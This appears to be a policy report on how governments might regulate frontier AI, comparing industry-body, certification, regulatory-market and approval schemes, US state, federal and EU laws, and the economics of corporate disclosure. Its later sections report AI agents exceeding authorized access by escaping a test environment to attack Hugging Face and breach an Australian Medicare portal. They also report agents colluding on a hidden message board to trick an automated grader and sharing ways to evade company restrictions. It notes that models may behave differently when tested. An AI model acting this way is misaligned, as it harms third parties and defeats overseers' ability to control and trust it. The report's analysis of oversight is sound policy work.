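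The body would decide which models count as "frontier" by their benchmark scores and update its safety tests perhaps every quarter. Its rules would apply to open and closed models from any country. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The plan had support from leaders of the companies it would regulate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios, and Altman and Musk praised it too. A week after the plan was published, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support was building. Nguyen and colleagues note that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in the similar proposal that the White House was reviewing.

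Companies could most easily weaken this plan by prolonging the voluntary stage. Hassabis says that the tests could become compulsory soon after they prove "effective and robust", but he gives no date and does not say who would decide. Developers would help to design the first tests, and could keep arguing that the science is too young for compulsory ones, as they have already argued against legislation. A developer could also try to score just below the frontier on the benchmarks. Hassabis answers that the frontier label would carry prestige. That may well attract companies that use benchmark scores to sell their models, but it would not attract a company that mainly wanted to avoid the tests.

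### A body with the force of law

Thomas proposes that Congress create a new agency to supervise an industry body, which every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending would have to join from the start. He suggests using the Frontier Model Forum, because every major American developer except xAI already belongs to it. The forum would write rules on matters such as minimum testing periods, outside audits and the share of revenue spent on safety, and the agency could override those rules.

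If a model scored above a set level on the forum's test for biological risk, the developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If it released the model anyway, the forum could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself. Because Congress would have authorized the arrangement, developers could agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would probably need similar authorization.

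The weak point is the board, where each member company would have a seat alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. Thomas expects about a dozen members, so the board would need at least 13 independent directors to have the outside majority that the SEC requires at FINRA. He asks for strong independent representation but doesn't give a number. Developers would also lend staff to the committees that write the audit rules, and could weaken a test while describing the change as a minor update. Under FINRA's timetable, the agency would have 60 days to reverse the change, but a developer could release a model in the meantime.

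Thomas admits that a small group of very powerful members is a danger. His remedies are independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. He adds that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000. He also argues that lobbying already influences policy, with less public scrutiny than his rulemaking process would bring.

He is probably right about scrutiny, but punishment is harder when there are few firms. When FINRA bars a brokerage, its customers can move to one of thousands of others. Barring a leading AI developer would disrupt millions of users, and perhaps the government's own work, so its rivals and the agency might doubt that anyone would do it. Fines and the suspension of a single model are more believable threats.

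### Ball's certified private bodies

Ball would let several private bodies compete, because he sees no reason to give regulation to a monopoly when we rarely trust monopolies with anything else. A government commission would license the bodies. Each would publish safety standards and annually audit the developers it certified. Developers could choose a body or stay out of the scheme.

A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. If a criminal used one of its models to commit fraud, the victims could not sue the developer for negligence. Ball compares the developer to a telephone company, which fraud victims can't sue either. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if one of its models escaped during testing and caused the damage.

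The protection matters because lawsuits are now the main legal pressure on developers. Ball thinks lawsuits work badly, since judges and juries without technical knowledge would set the standards, and only about half the money awarded in such cases reaches the victims. But under his scheme some victims would get nothing from the developer. The public gains only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of a lawsuit would have.

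Developers could weaken the scheme by choosing the most lenient certifier. Ball would deter this with collective punishment. If companies A and B use the same lenient certifier and B's poorly supervised model causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's license, and both companies then lose their legal protection. This gives A a reason to avoid lenient certifiers, or to press its own to be strict with B.

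Thomas objects that Ball also wants small bodies for specialized parts of the industry, and a body with one or two members would exert little peer pressure. If one body instead certified most of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to revoke its license, because doing so would expose them all to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and means it only for serious misconduct, so a certifier that was somewhat too lenient would probably keep its license and its customers.

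### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his design from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which presents an idea the two first published in 2019. Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who praised Hassabis's plan, so his company would be among those regulated. Hadfield and Clark would make participation compulsory. A government would choose the result it wanted, license several private regulators able to achieve it, and require each developer to hire one. The regulators would compete on price and convenience, but the government would hold them all to the same result.

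They think competition would draw investment into better ways of checking AI, much as it does into AI itself. They also share some of the distrust of industry. They argue that companies and engineers' committees have no mandate to decide how much unfairness or economic disruption to accept in return for a more useful system, because that is a question of values. In their view, elected governments should therefore set the goals and leave the methods to private firms.

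To reduce the risk of biological weapons, for example, a government would appoint experts to license companies that do red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. To get a license, a company would have to show that its methods could establish with high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. Every frontier developer would have to pay a licensed company to test its models.

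Because developers are free to switch regulators, a private regulator could be lenient to keep its clients. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would check results and revoke the licenses of regulators that cheated, and that competing regulators would have a reason to expose one another. They warn that this fails if the government neglects its part, and give the example of credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis had no formal government oversight and were largely safe from lawsuits over their mistakes.

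Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies. Frontier AI wouldn't get this benefit, because it has only about a dozen companies. With five regulators, each would have two or three clients and could lose a third or half of its income if one left. They accept that a market with only two or three developers could hardly support competing regulators, and frontier AI is not far from that.

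Measuring results is a deeper problem. The approach suits self-driving cars, because a government can count crashes and compare regulators, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose that the developers under a lenient regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a strict one have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the lenient regulator would still have a clean record with 95% probability, and the strict one with 99.5%. Their records would most likely look identical, even though the annual risk is ten times as high under the lenient regulator.

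The expert group is meant to solve this by judging the quality of the tests instead of waiting for a disaster. Thomas replies that the group would then have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the private regulators' work. Hadfield and Clark agree that the government would need more technical experts, though fewer than if it did all the regulating itself. Thomas would rather have the industry body do the audits, or require auditors to follow set procedures. Procedures are easier to verify, but a developer can follow all of them and still release a dangerous model.

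## The case for a public regulator that can refuse permission

Every scheme for private regulation leaves much of the checking to people whom developers pay. Supporters of a public regulator want someone who gains nothing from a release to make the final decision.

The argument for a regulator that can refuse permission holds even if developers are honest. Suppose a release would earn a developer $2 billion and benefit its customers by another $1 billion, but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society would be better off without the release. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Its executives could estimate the risk correctly and still decide to go ahead.

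A government power to block models would partly correct this. Approval regulation, under which nobody may sell or use a product until a public authority permits it, also requires the company to prove safety instead of requiring the government to prove danger. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was in Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge. An official could not have proved danger from those tests, but a company that had to prove safety would have had to keep the model off the market until somebody devised a better test, and would have had a strong reason to pay for one.

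Support for public rules is broader than support for requiring government approval of each model in advance. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for compulsory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". A government could set those standards, require audits and punish violations afterward without approving each model in advance.

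### How approval would work

*Certified Safe* (2024) is an early and unusually detailed design for an AI regulator. It adapts the FAA's process for certifying new types of aircraft and assigns it to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The process would cover any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 operations.

1. While planning the model, the developer reports how much computing power it will use. Projects below the threshold usually need nothing more.
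2. Before training, the developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model and its data, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. It must also show that its data centers are secure and that its safeguards could handle a somewhat more capable model than it expects.
3. During training, the agency compares the model with those predictions, and can pause the work if the model is far more capable than expected. Meanwhile, the agency writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans a test for each.
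4. After training, the developer runs the tests and argues that the model meets every requirement. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the developer which ones.
5. After release, the developer keeps testing the model and reports incidents. The agency inspects the company and can fine it or withdraw its approval.

A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts would make the main decisions. It would approve a model only for particular uses, and any other use would be illegal. A model approved only for use by a few trusted employees might therefore face fewer requirements than a public chatbot.

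Developers have a reason to predict accurately, because they have to pay for safeguards they don't need if they predict too high and risk a pause in training if they predict too low.

The standard for approval is harder to copy from aviation, where rules are very specific. An aircraft's emergency lights, for instance, must have enough power for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs bring extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. *Certified Safe* calls for testable AI requirements that are just as specific and together cover every serious danger, but it does not list them. It suggests relying more on general principles while regulators gain experience. The first approvals would therefore depend heavily on the board members' judgment.

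### State, federal and European rules

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead.

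New York and Illinois took a similar approach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

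Federal proposals became much stronger in the second half of 2026. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, dated 23 July in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), mainly required disclosure, audits and incident reports. It also included an emergency power, which is why *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes it as a bill about visibility "with a big stick attached". In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

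By 4 December there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the closest to *Certified Safe*, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
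- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside companies. They would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research by requiring human oversight.

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power than the state laws do, though it does not require approval for frontier models. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. The European Commission can evaluate these models itself and demand that developers restrict or recall them.

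The Act comes closer to requiring approval for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in hiring. These must pass an assessment before sale, though the company that makes the system often conducts it. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| Law or proposal | Who must report | Who checks | Can anyone stop a model? |
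|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The state, which can seek fines, but no compulsory outside auditor | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | State regulators | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors, from 2028 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Frontier developers | Independent organizations | Yes, the government can block it |
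| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Independent organizations | Yes, and no release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes, the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European Commission | Yes, the Commission can demand a restriction or recall |

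Meanwhile, the Trump administration had begun running something like an approval process without a statute. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, pointed out that the administration had not published its framework. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or even who had access to it. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

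### What happens when the evaluator is late

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a model whatever it found, and that a developer could release the model without an evaluation if CAISI missed its deadline.

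Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, 30 a year in total, and CAISI has enough staff to evaluate 12 a year. Under OpenAI's design, 18 models a year would go on sale without a completed evaluation. If models had to wait for CAISI instead, the queue would grow by 18 a year, and some models would be obsolete before CAISI approved them.

The choice also affects whether developers want CAISI to have a bigger budget. They have little reason to support one if they can release a model when its evaluation is late, but a strong reason to lobby for more evaluators if they have to wait.

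A deadline prevents officials from keeping a model off the market indefinitely by doing nothing. The 1938 American drug law set a limit of 60 days, but officials could refuse a drug within that time, and CAISI would not have that power. A compromise would be to keep the model off the market after the deadline but let the developer ask a court to order a decision. The agency would then have to explain its delay, but a staff shortage would not force it to let an unexamined model through.

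Khan also warns that OpenAI's plan could free developers from state rules before a federal replacement is working. Congress could override state laws on the day it passed a bill, but CAISI might need years to develop its tests.

### Whether the government could judge a model

CAISI would need many more technical experts to examine every frontier release. Khan thinks the government could acquire the people and methods it lacks. It already has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can match, but officials would have to solve problems with security clearances and data sharing before evaluators could use them. Khan adds that because there are only about five leading American developers, government evaluations might be faster and more independent than those of a private auditing industry built from scratch.

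The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would have independent organizations do the testing instead. The government would then need to hire fewer testers, but it would still need enough experts to recognize a poor evaluation.

*Certified Safe* left open how serious the staffing problem would be, partly because a high computing threshold would keep the number of applications small. But it assumed that each developer would release a new generation of models every year or two. Leading developers now release models several times a year, so an agency would have to work much faster or examine only the larger changes. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin after 18 months, which would at least give the regulator time to hire. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the draft's biggest problem, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

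A regulator with more money could hire more staff, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. *Certified Safe* rates five obstacles to approval regulation as "deep", meaning that approval regulation cannot succeed without a lot more work on them. Two of these are writing a complete list of safety requirements and showing that a model meets each one. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint, noting that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement.

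Even a clear test can prove only a limited amount. If a model completes 3,000 trials without a dangerous failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that it fails less often than about once in 1,000 trials. At that rate, a model that handled a million similar requests a day could still fail on 1,000 of them. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

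The trials must also resemble real use. Volkswagen equipped 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not in normal driving. A developer could do something similar by testing one model and releasing another. A model might also behave well during tests and badly afterward, even if its developer did not intend it.

Some advocates want the government to start by defining the hazards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each, as the government does for dangerous pathogens. This would stop each company from inventing its own scale. But a developer may not know everything its model can do, whereas a laboratory usually knows which virus it is handling. Hazard levels would therefore help more with choosing safeguards than with finding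 out which models need them.

Another reply is that uncertainty is a reason to wait, especially when a mistake could be irreversible. This is persuasive for models that show signs of very dangerous capabilities. But requiring approval would amount to a ban if no available evidence could satisfy the regulator, and would be a formality if the regulator accepted whatever evidence existed. An approval law therefore has to specify how much risk is acceptable, or who decides.

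### Delay and foreign competition

Critics have long argued that requiring approval would slow AI down. The AI Now Institute quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who called an FDA for algorithms a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Delay would also hold back safer models, so people would use older ones for longer.

*Certified Safe* proposes limiting the delay by having the agency and the developer plan the tests while the model is still training. The developer would then submit results as they came in, so the agency could start its review early. Developers could also make safety fixes to approved models without taking them off the market, although the agency might repeat some tests.

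The effect on foreign competition depends partly on which activities need permission. If a developer needs approval only for release, as under the MONITOR Act, it could lose sales during the wait but keep using the model in its own research. Its technical lead over Chinese companies might shrink very little. The SAFE AI Act could also delay internal use, which would slow research directly but cover dangers that arise before release.

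*Certified Safe* treats the effect on America's lead as another deep obstacle, but also argues that requiring approval before training could protect that lead, because a developer would have to secure its data centers first. A foreign government that stole a model's weights would get most of the benefit of training the model without paying for it. This is a good argument for compulsory security, but Congress could require that without making developers wait for permission to train.

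### Political misuse and capture

An official who can refuse permission can also use that power for political ends. A president might delay a model because its developer had criticized the administration, or approve a weak application from an ally. The risk is greater when a company needs approval to release a model than when the regulator only has the power to block a release, because officials could harm the company by not answering its application.

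Supporters can reply that the government already interferes with releases, as it did with Anthropic in June, under rules the public cannot read. A statute could require the regulator to publish its standards, give written reasons and allow appeals. Amodei's June proposal paired a blocking power with safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic's later draft bill would have required officials to go to court. Khan notes that federal agencies normally have to invite public comment and give reasons when they change binding rules, a process that OpenAI's blueprint leaves out.

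This is a strong reply to anyone who would keep the present arrangement. It is weaker against people who want the government to have no such power, because a law would make the power permanent and a later president could appoint a more compliant regulator. An independent board and firm deadlines would reduce that danger but not remove it.

The regulated companies might also capture the agency. Ball worried more about capture by other professions, but AI developers would have far more contact with the agency's staff. Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, officials and developers would begin discussing a model before training and work together for months on its requirements and tests. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is constantly open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge. The AI Now Institute feared that an FDA for AI could become a box-ticking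 exercise and create opportunities for capture.

Advocates would protect the agency from capture by giving it secret tests, independent experts and the right to inspect companies itself rather than rely on their reports. The agency would then depend less on developers for facts, but only if it had people who could design the tests and interpret the results. An understaffed agency would be slower, and also easier to capture because it would have to borrow more of its expertise from the companies.

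Liability could limit the damage if the agency became too friendly with the companies it regulates. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A developer would then have a reason to look for dangers that the regulator had missed, as long as courts did not treat government approval as a defense.

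## Whether a government can rely on what companies disclose

Nearly every AI law and proposal depends on information that developers supply. California's law mostly requires developers to disclose information, and even a licensing agency would start from the developer's own tests. Some of what a company tells a government is a judgment that no outsider can check, such as how dangerous its next models will be. Other claims concern facts that leave a record, such as a test score or a server log. Economists worked out in the early 1980s that a government should believe these two kinds of claims to very different degrees.

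### Warnings that nobody can check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes an adviser who knows something a decision-maker does not. Suppose the danger of frontier AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows the number. The public wants the strictness of the rules to equal the danger, so a danger of 0.5 calls for a strictness of 0.5. The company wants rules 0.1 stricter than the public does, perhaps because stricter rules would burden its rivals.

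If the regulator believed every number it was given, a company that estimated the danger at 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would start adding 0.2, and soon the regulator could infer nothing from the reports.

The regulator can still believe a message that is vague enough that the company never gains by lying. Suppose the company says only "low" or "high". The regulator takes "low" to mean a danger between 0 and 0.3 and "high" to mean one between 0.3 and 1, and sets the rules at the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A company that sees a danger of 0.2 wants rules of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly says "low". One that sees 0.5 wants 0.6, so it honestly says "high". The split falls at 0.3 because a company that sees exactly that danger wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

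The company can't credibly report anything more precise. For honesty to be in its interest at every boundary, each range has to be 0.4 wider than the one below it, and three such ranges don't fit between 0 and 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two don't fit, and the regulator might as well ignore the company's report.

If the company wants rules that are laxer by 0.1, the same reasoning moves the split to 0.7.

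| What the company wants | Danger the regulator should assume after a warning | Danger it should assume after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Rules stricter by 0.1 | 0.65 (range 0.3 to 1) | 0.15 (range 0 to 0.3) |
| Rules laxer by 0.1 | 0.85 (range 0.7 to 1) | 0.35 (range 0 to 0.7) |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.74 | 0.26 |

A warning is therefore stronger evidence of danger when it comes from a company that would prefer lax rules, because such a company speaks up only when the danger is great. The two camps in the dispute about capture disagree about which way companies are biased. Those who share Sacks's suspicions think developers want stricter rules than the public needs, so they should discount the warnings. Those who think industry mostly weakens the rules should take the same warnings very seriously and distrust the reassurances. Many critics accuse the companies of lobbying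 against regulation but also dismiss their warnings as hype, which is hard to justify if the lobbying and the warnings concern the same danger.

Trusting some of a company's disclosures while doubting others is easier to justify if they concern different dangers. A developer might welcome strict rules on biological weapons, which its product rarely involves, and resist rules on copyright, which would cost it money now. Kayser-Bril makes roughly this complaint. Crawford and Sobel's result applies to one question at a time, so a regulator has to ask what the company stands to gain on each.

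In his September essay, Amodei forecast a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet, which no official could verify. He also wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. That disclosure deserves more weight than the forecast because it embarrassed his own company and an official could ask to see the records. Actions that go against a company's commercial interests, such as delaying a training run, can also give officials information that statements can't.

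### Test results and the meaning of silence

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a more hopeful result in 1981. They considered facts that a company can withhold but cannot fake. Suppose an AI model gets a safety score between 0 and 100, where higher is safer and all scores are equally likely. The company may publish the score or withhold it.

If the regulator assumed that a silent company had an average score of 50, every company with more than 50 would publish. The remaining silent companies would then average 25, so every company with more than 25 would publish as well. This would continue until only the worst score remained hidden. The regulator would therefore treat silence as a sign of a bad score, and would learn nearly everything without forcing any company to disclose.

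The argument fails if the regulator can't tell whether a silent company has a test result at all, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company never ran the test. The regulator then can't distinguish a company with nothing to disclose from one withholding a poor score. In equilibrium, the regulator assumes a score of about 41 for any silent company, so companies that scored less than that keep quiet.

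| Chance that the company has a result | Scores it does better to hide |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | Below 9 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 50% | Below 41 |

If there is even a 1% chance that a company disclosed nothing because it had no test results, companies with the worst results can use that excuse to withhold them, and those are the results a regulator most needs. A law can remove the excuse by requiring every developer to run a specified test by a certain date and file the result. A law that covers only the results a company happens to have is weaker, and may give the company a reason not to test.

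The same difficulty arises when a company has good reason to keep something secret. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on protecting model weights, for example, they couldn't distinguish poor security from security that a company hadn't disclosed. If companies reported confidentially to an agency, it could tell the two apart, because it could treat silence as a refusal to answer.

### How OpenAI's silences looked from outside

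In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. Agents running on those models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July, found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and disclosed this publicly the next day.

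For about a week, then, OpenAI did not report the breach because it did not know about it. No disclosure rule would have produced a report in that week, and an official who inferred from the silence that OpenAI was hiding a breach would have been wrong, even though a breach had occurred.

In May, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, to share ways of cheating on tasks and evading the company's restrictions. The Next Web reports that two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, discovered this in late August by searching the open web for signs of unauthorized agents, without a tip or access to OpenAI's systems. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known for weeks but said nothing while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair. OpenAI confirmed the DseWiki incident only after Reuters published the story (Nolan, 2026). In a letter to Altman,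 Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited the researchers' suggestion that the company knew by June and had cut off the agents' access to the site, and asked when it had found out.

On 26 August, before the Reuters story appeared, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the Hugging Face attack. Readers could easily have taken it as a sign that the company had disclosed everything. In Grossman and Milgrom's argument, the regulator notices a missing score because it knows that a score should exist. The public did not yet know about the German wiki, so it had no reason to ask about it.

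An OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal in June and reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government may have lost time too, since emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed delays on its side.

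Reporting deadlines like New York's 72 hours would only partly help in such cases. The report would go to officials in New York, and a breach with minor effects might not count as a critical incident. The deadline also can't start until someone at the company notices the breach, so a developer with poor monitoring would have more time than one with good monitoring, unless the law also required good monitoring.

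Officials can demand documents once they know something has happened. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A single member of Congress cannot issue a subpoena. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August and received a reply three weeks later that he called insufficient. Casar (2026) listed the questions still open, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorized limits.

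The company had overlooked the largest of these incidents for a week, so it might not have had the missing numbers, though he might reasonably have assumed the worst from their absence. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Much of the bad news came out, but after outsiders had found some of it and officials had started asking for the rest.

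### Burying a regulator in material

A company can also disclose too much. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in 2010. American agencies must consider the public comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they ignored a serious objection. The law puts no useful limit on how much anyone may submit, so a company with enough experts can file thousands of pages of technical material, all of which may be true. Officials spend their time answering it, and groups with less money stop trying to keep up.

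Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in American AI policy. They collected 13,698 responses to 40 requests for comment on AI from 10 federal agencies. They dropped form letters, appended material, and comments shorter than two pages (most of them from individuals), which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract every citation and checked its output against 107 comments they had annotated by hand.

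At equal length, comments from trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Businesses mainly cited websites, and cited research articles about 83% less often. Universities cited research roughly eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support for information capture. They also note that companies that call for "evidence-based" policy supply rather little evidence when an agency asks for it.

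This finding about what companies put in writing is useful, but it only partly tests Wagner's theory, which concerns the total amount of material. The researchers compared comments of equal length, which removed any advantage a company gains by writing more. They also dropped appended reports, which removed some of the bulk that could overwhelm an official. Their result shows that a page from a business contains fewer sources than a page from a university. Pages with few sources could still overwhelm a regulator, and they would be harder to check.

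Trade associations may do some of the work that individual companies avoid. They cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Agencies have to defend their rules in court, so an argument built on statutes may be more useful to a lobbyist than studies are. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites a separate analysis by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments did not accompany a change to the binding text. Agencies apparently answer many comments so that their rules will survive a lawsuit. That fits Wagner's account of how officials spend their time, but it also suggests that overwhelming them with comments often fails to change the rule.

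The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other organizations did, but they found no reliable difference. Over half of the organizations they examined cited themselves at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Only 10 of those 38 were businesses, and 13 were civil society groups. The method probably misses some self-citations by businesses, because it identifies authors better for research articles than for websites, which businesses prefer to cite. Still, an official worried about circular evidence should check who wrote a source, whatever kind of organization cites it.

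The study could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the requests for comment have not led to one. Comments are also the most public way to influence an agency. A company that wanted to overwhelm or mislead officials might prefer private meetings, which a count of citations would miss.

### What outside investigators saw at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack,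 mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could trick it.

These findings were bad for OpenAI, so the company had not simply bought a favorable report. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. They received around 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They called the exercise an excellent precedent.

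The investigators could also check for some kinds of selective disclosure. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. They found this data too limited, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set. They then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant activity. If OpenAI had withheld the worst transcripts, many of the messages would have had no match.

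That test works only within the boundaries of the investigation, and OpenAI had a large say in setting them. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The dates excluded the agents' use of message boards since May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The public learned about the German wiki nine days after the report came out.

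OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, except its general scope and terms. The investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they had noted a redaction. The exception for scope and terms may have been the most valuable part of the agreement, because it let readers see what the investigators had not examined. Readers need to know that before they can treat a gap as suspicious. Casar relied on this information when he complained about the narrow dates and when he objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" is no substitute for releasing the logs.

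Releasing them might have satisfied Casar, but few people could have read them. The message board alone contained about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, and a single transcript could contain millions of tokens. This was Wagner's problem, though nobody was trying to overwhelm the investigators, who had asked for more data. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Agents running on the same model had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators said they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

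A government agency would have needed similar help to read the material, but it could have used a model from a different developer and set its own dates. AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, who once worked at OpenAI, on the usual objection that giving outsiders such access would expose trade secrets. She said that builders of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property, and outsiders still get access to those systems.

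OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security company CrowdStrike among those who validated its key findings. But the METR and Redwood investigators did not see that document before publication or check its claims, so their report does not confirm everything in it.

### Employees who could tell

Employees can make it harder for a company to hide a test result, because they know whether the test was run and what happened. Suppose 20 people know about an alarming result and each has a 5% chance of reporting it to a regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If they become more cautious and each person's chance of reporting drops to 1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. A company that expects a leak may as well disclose the result itself, so a small change in how safe employees feel can have a large effect on what a government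 learns.

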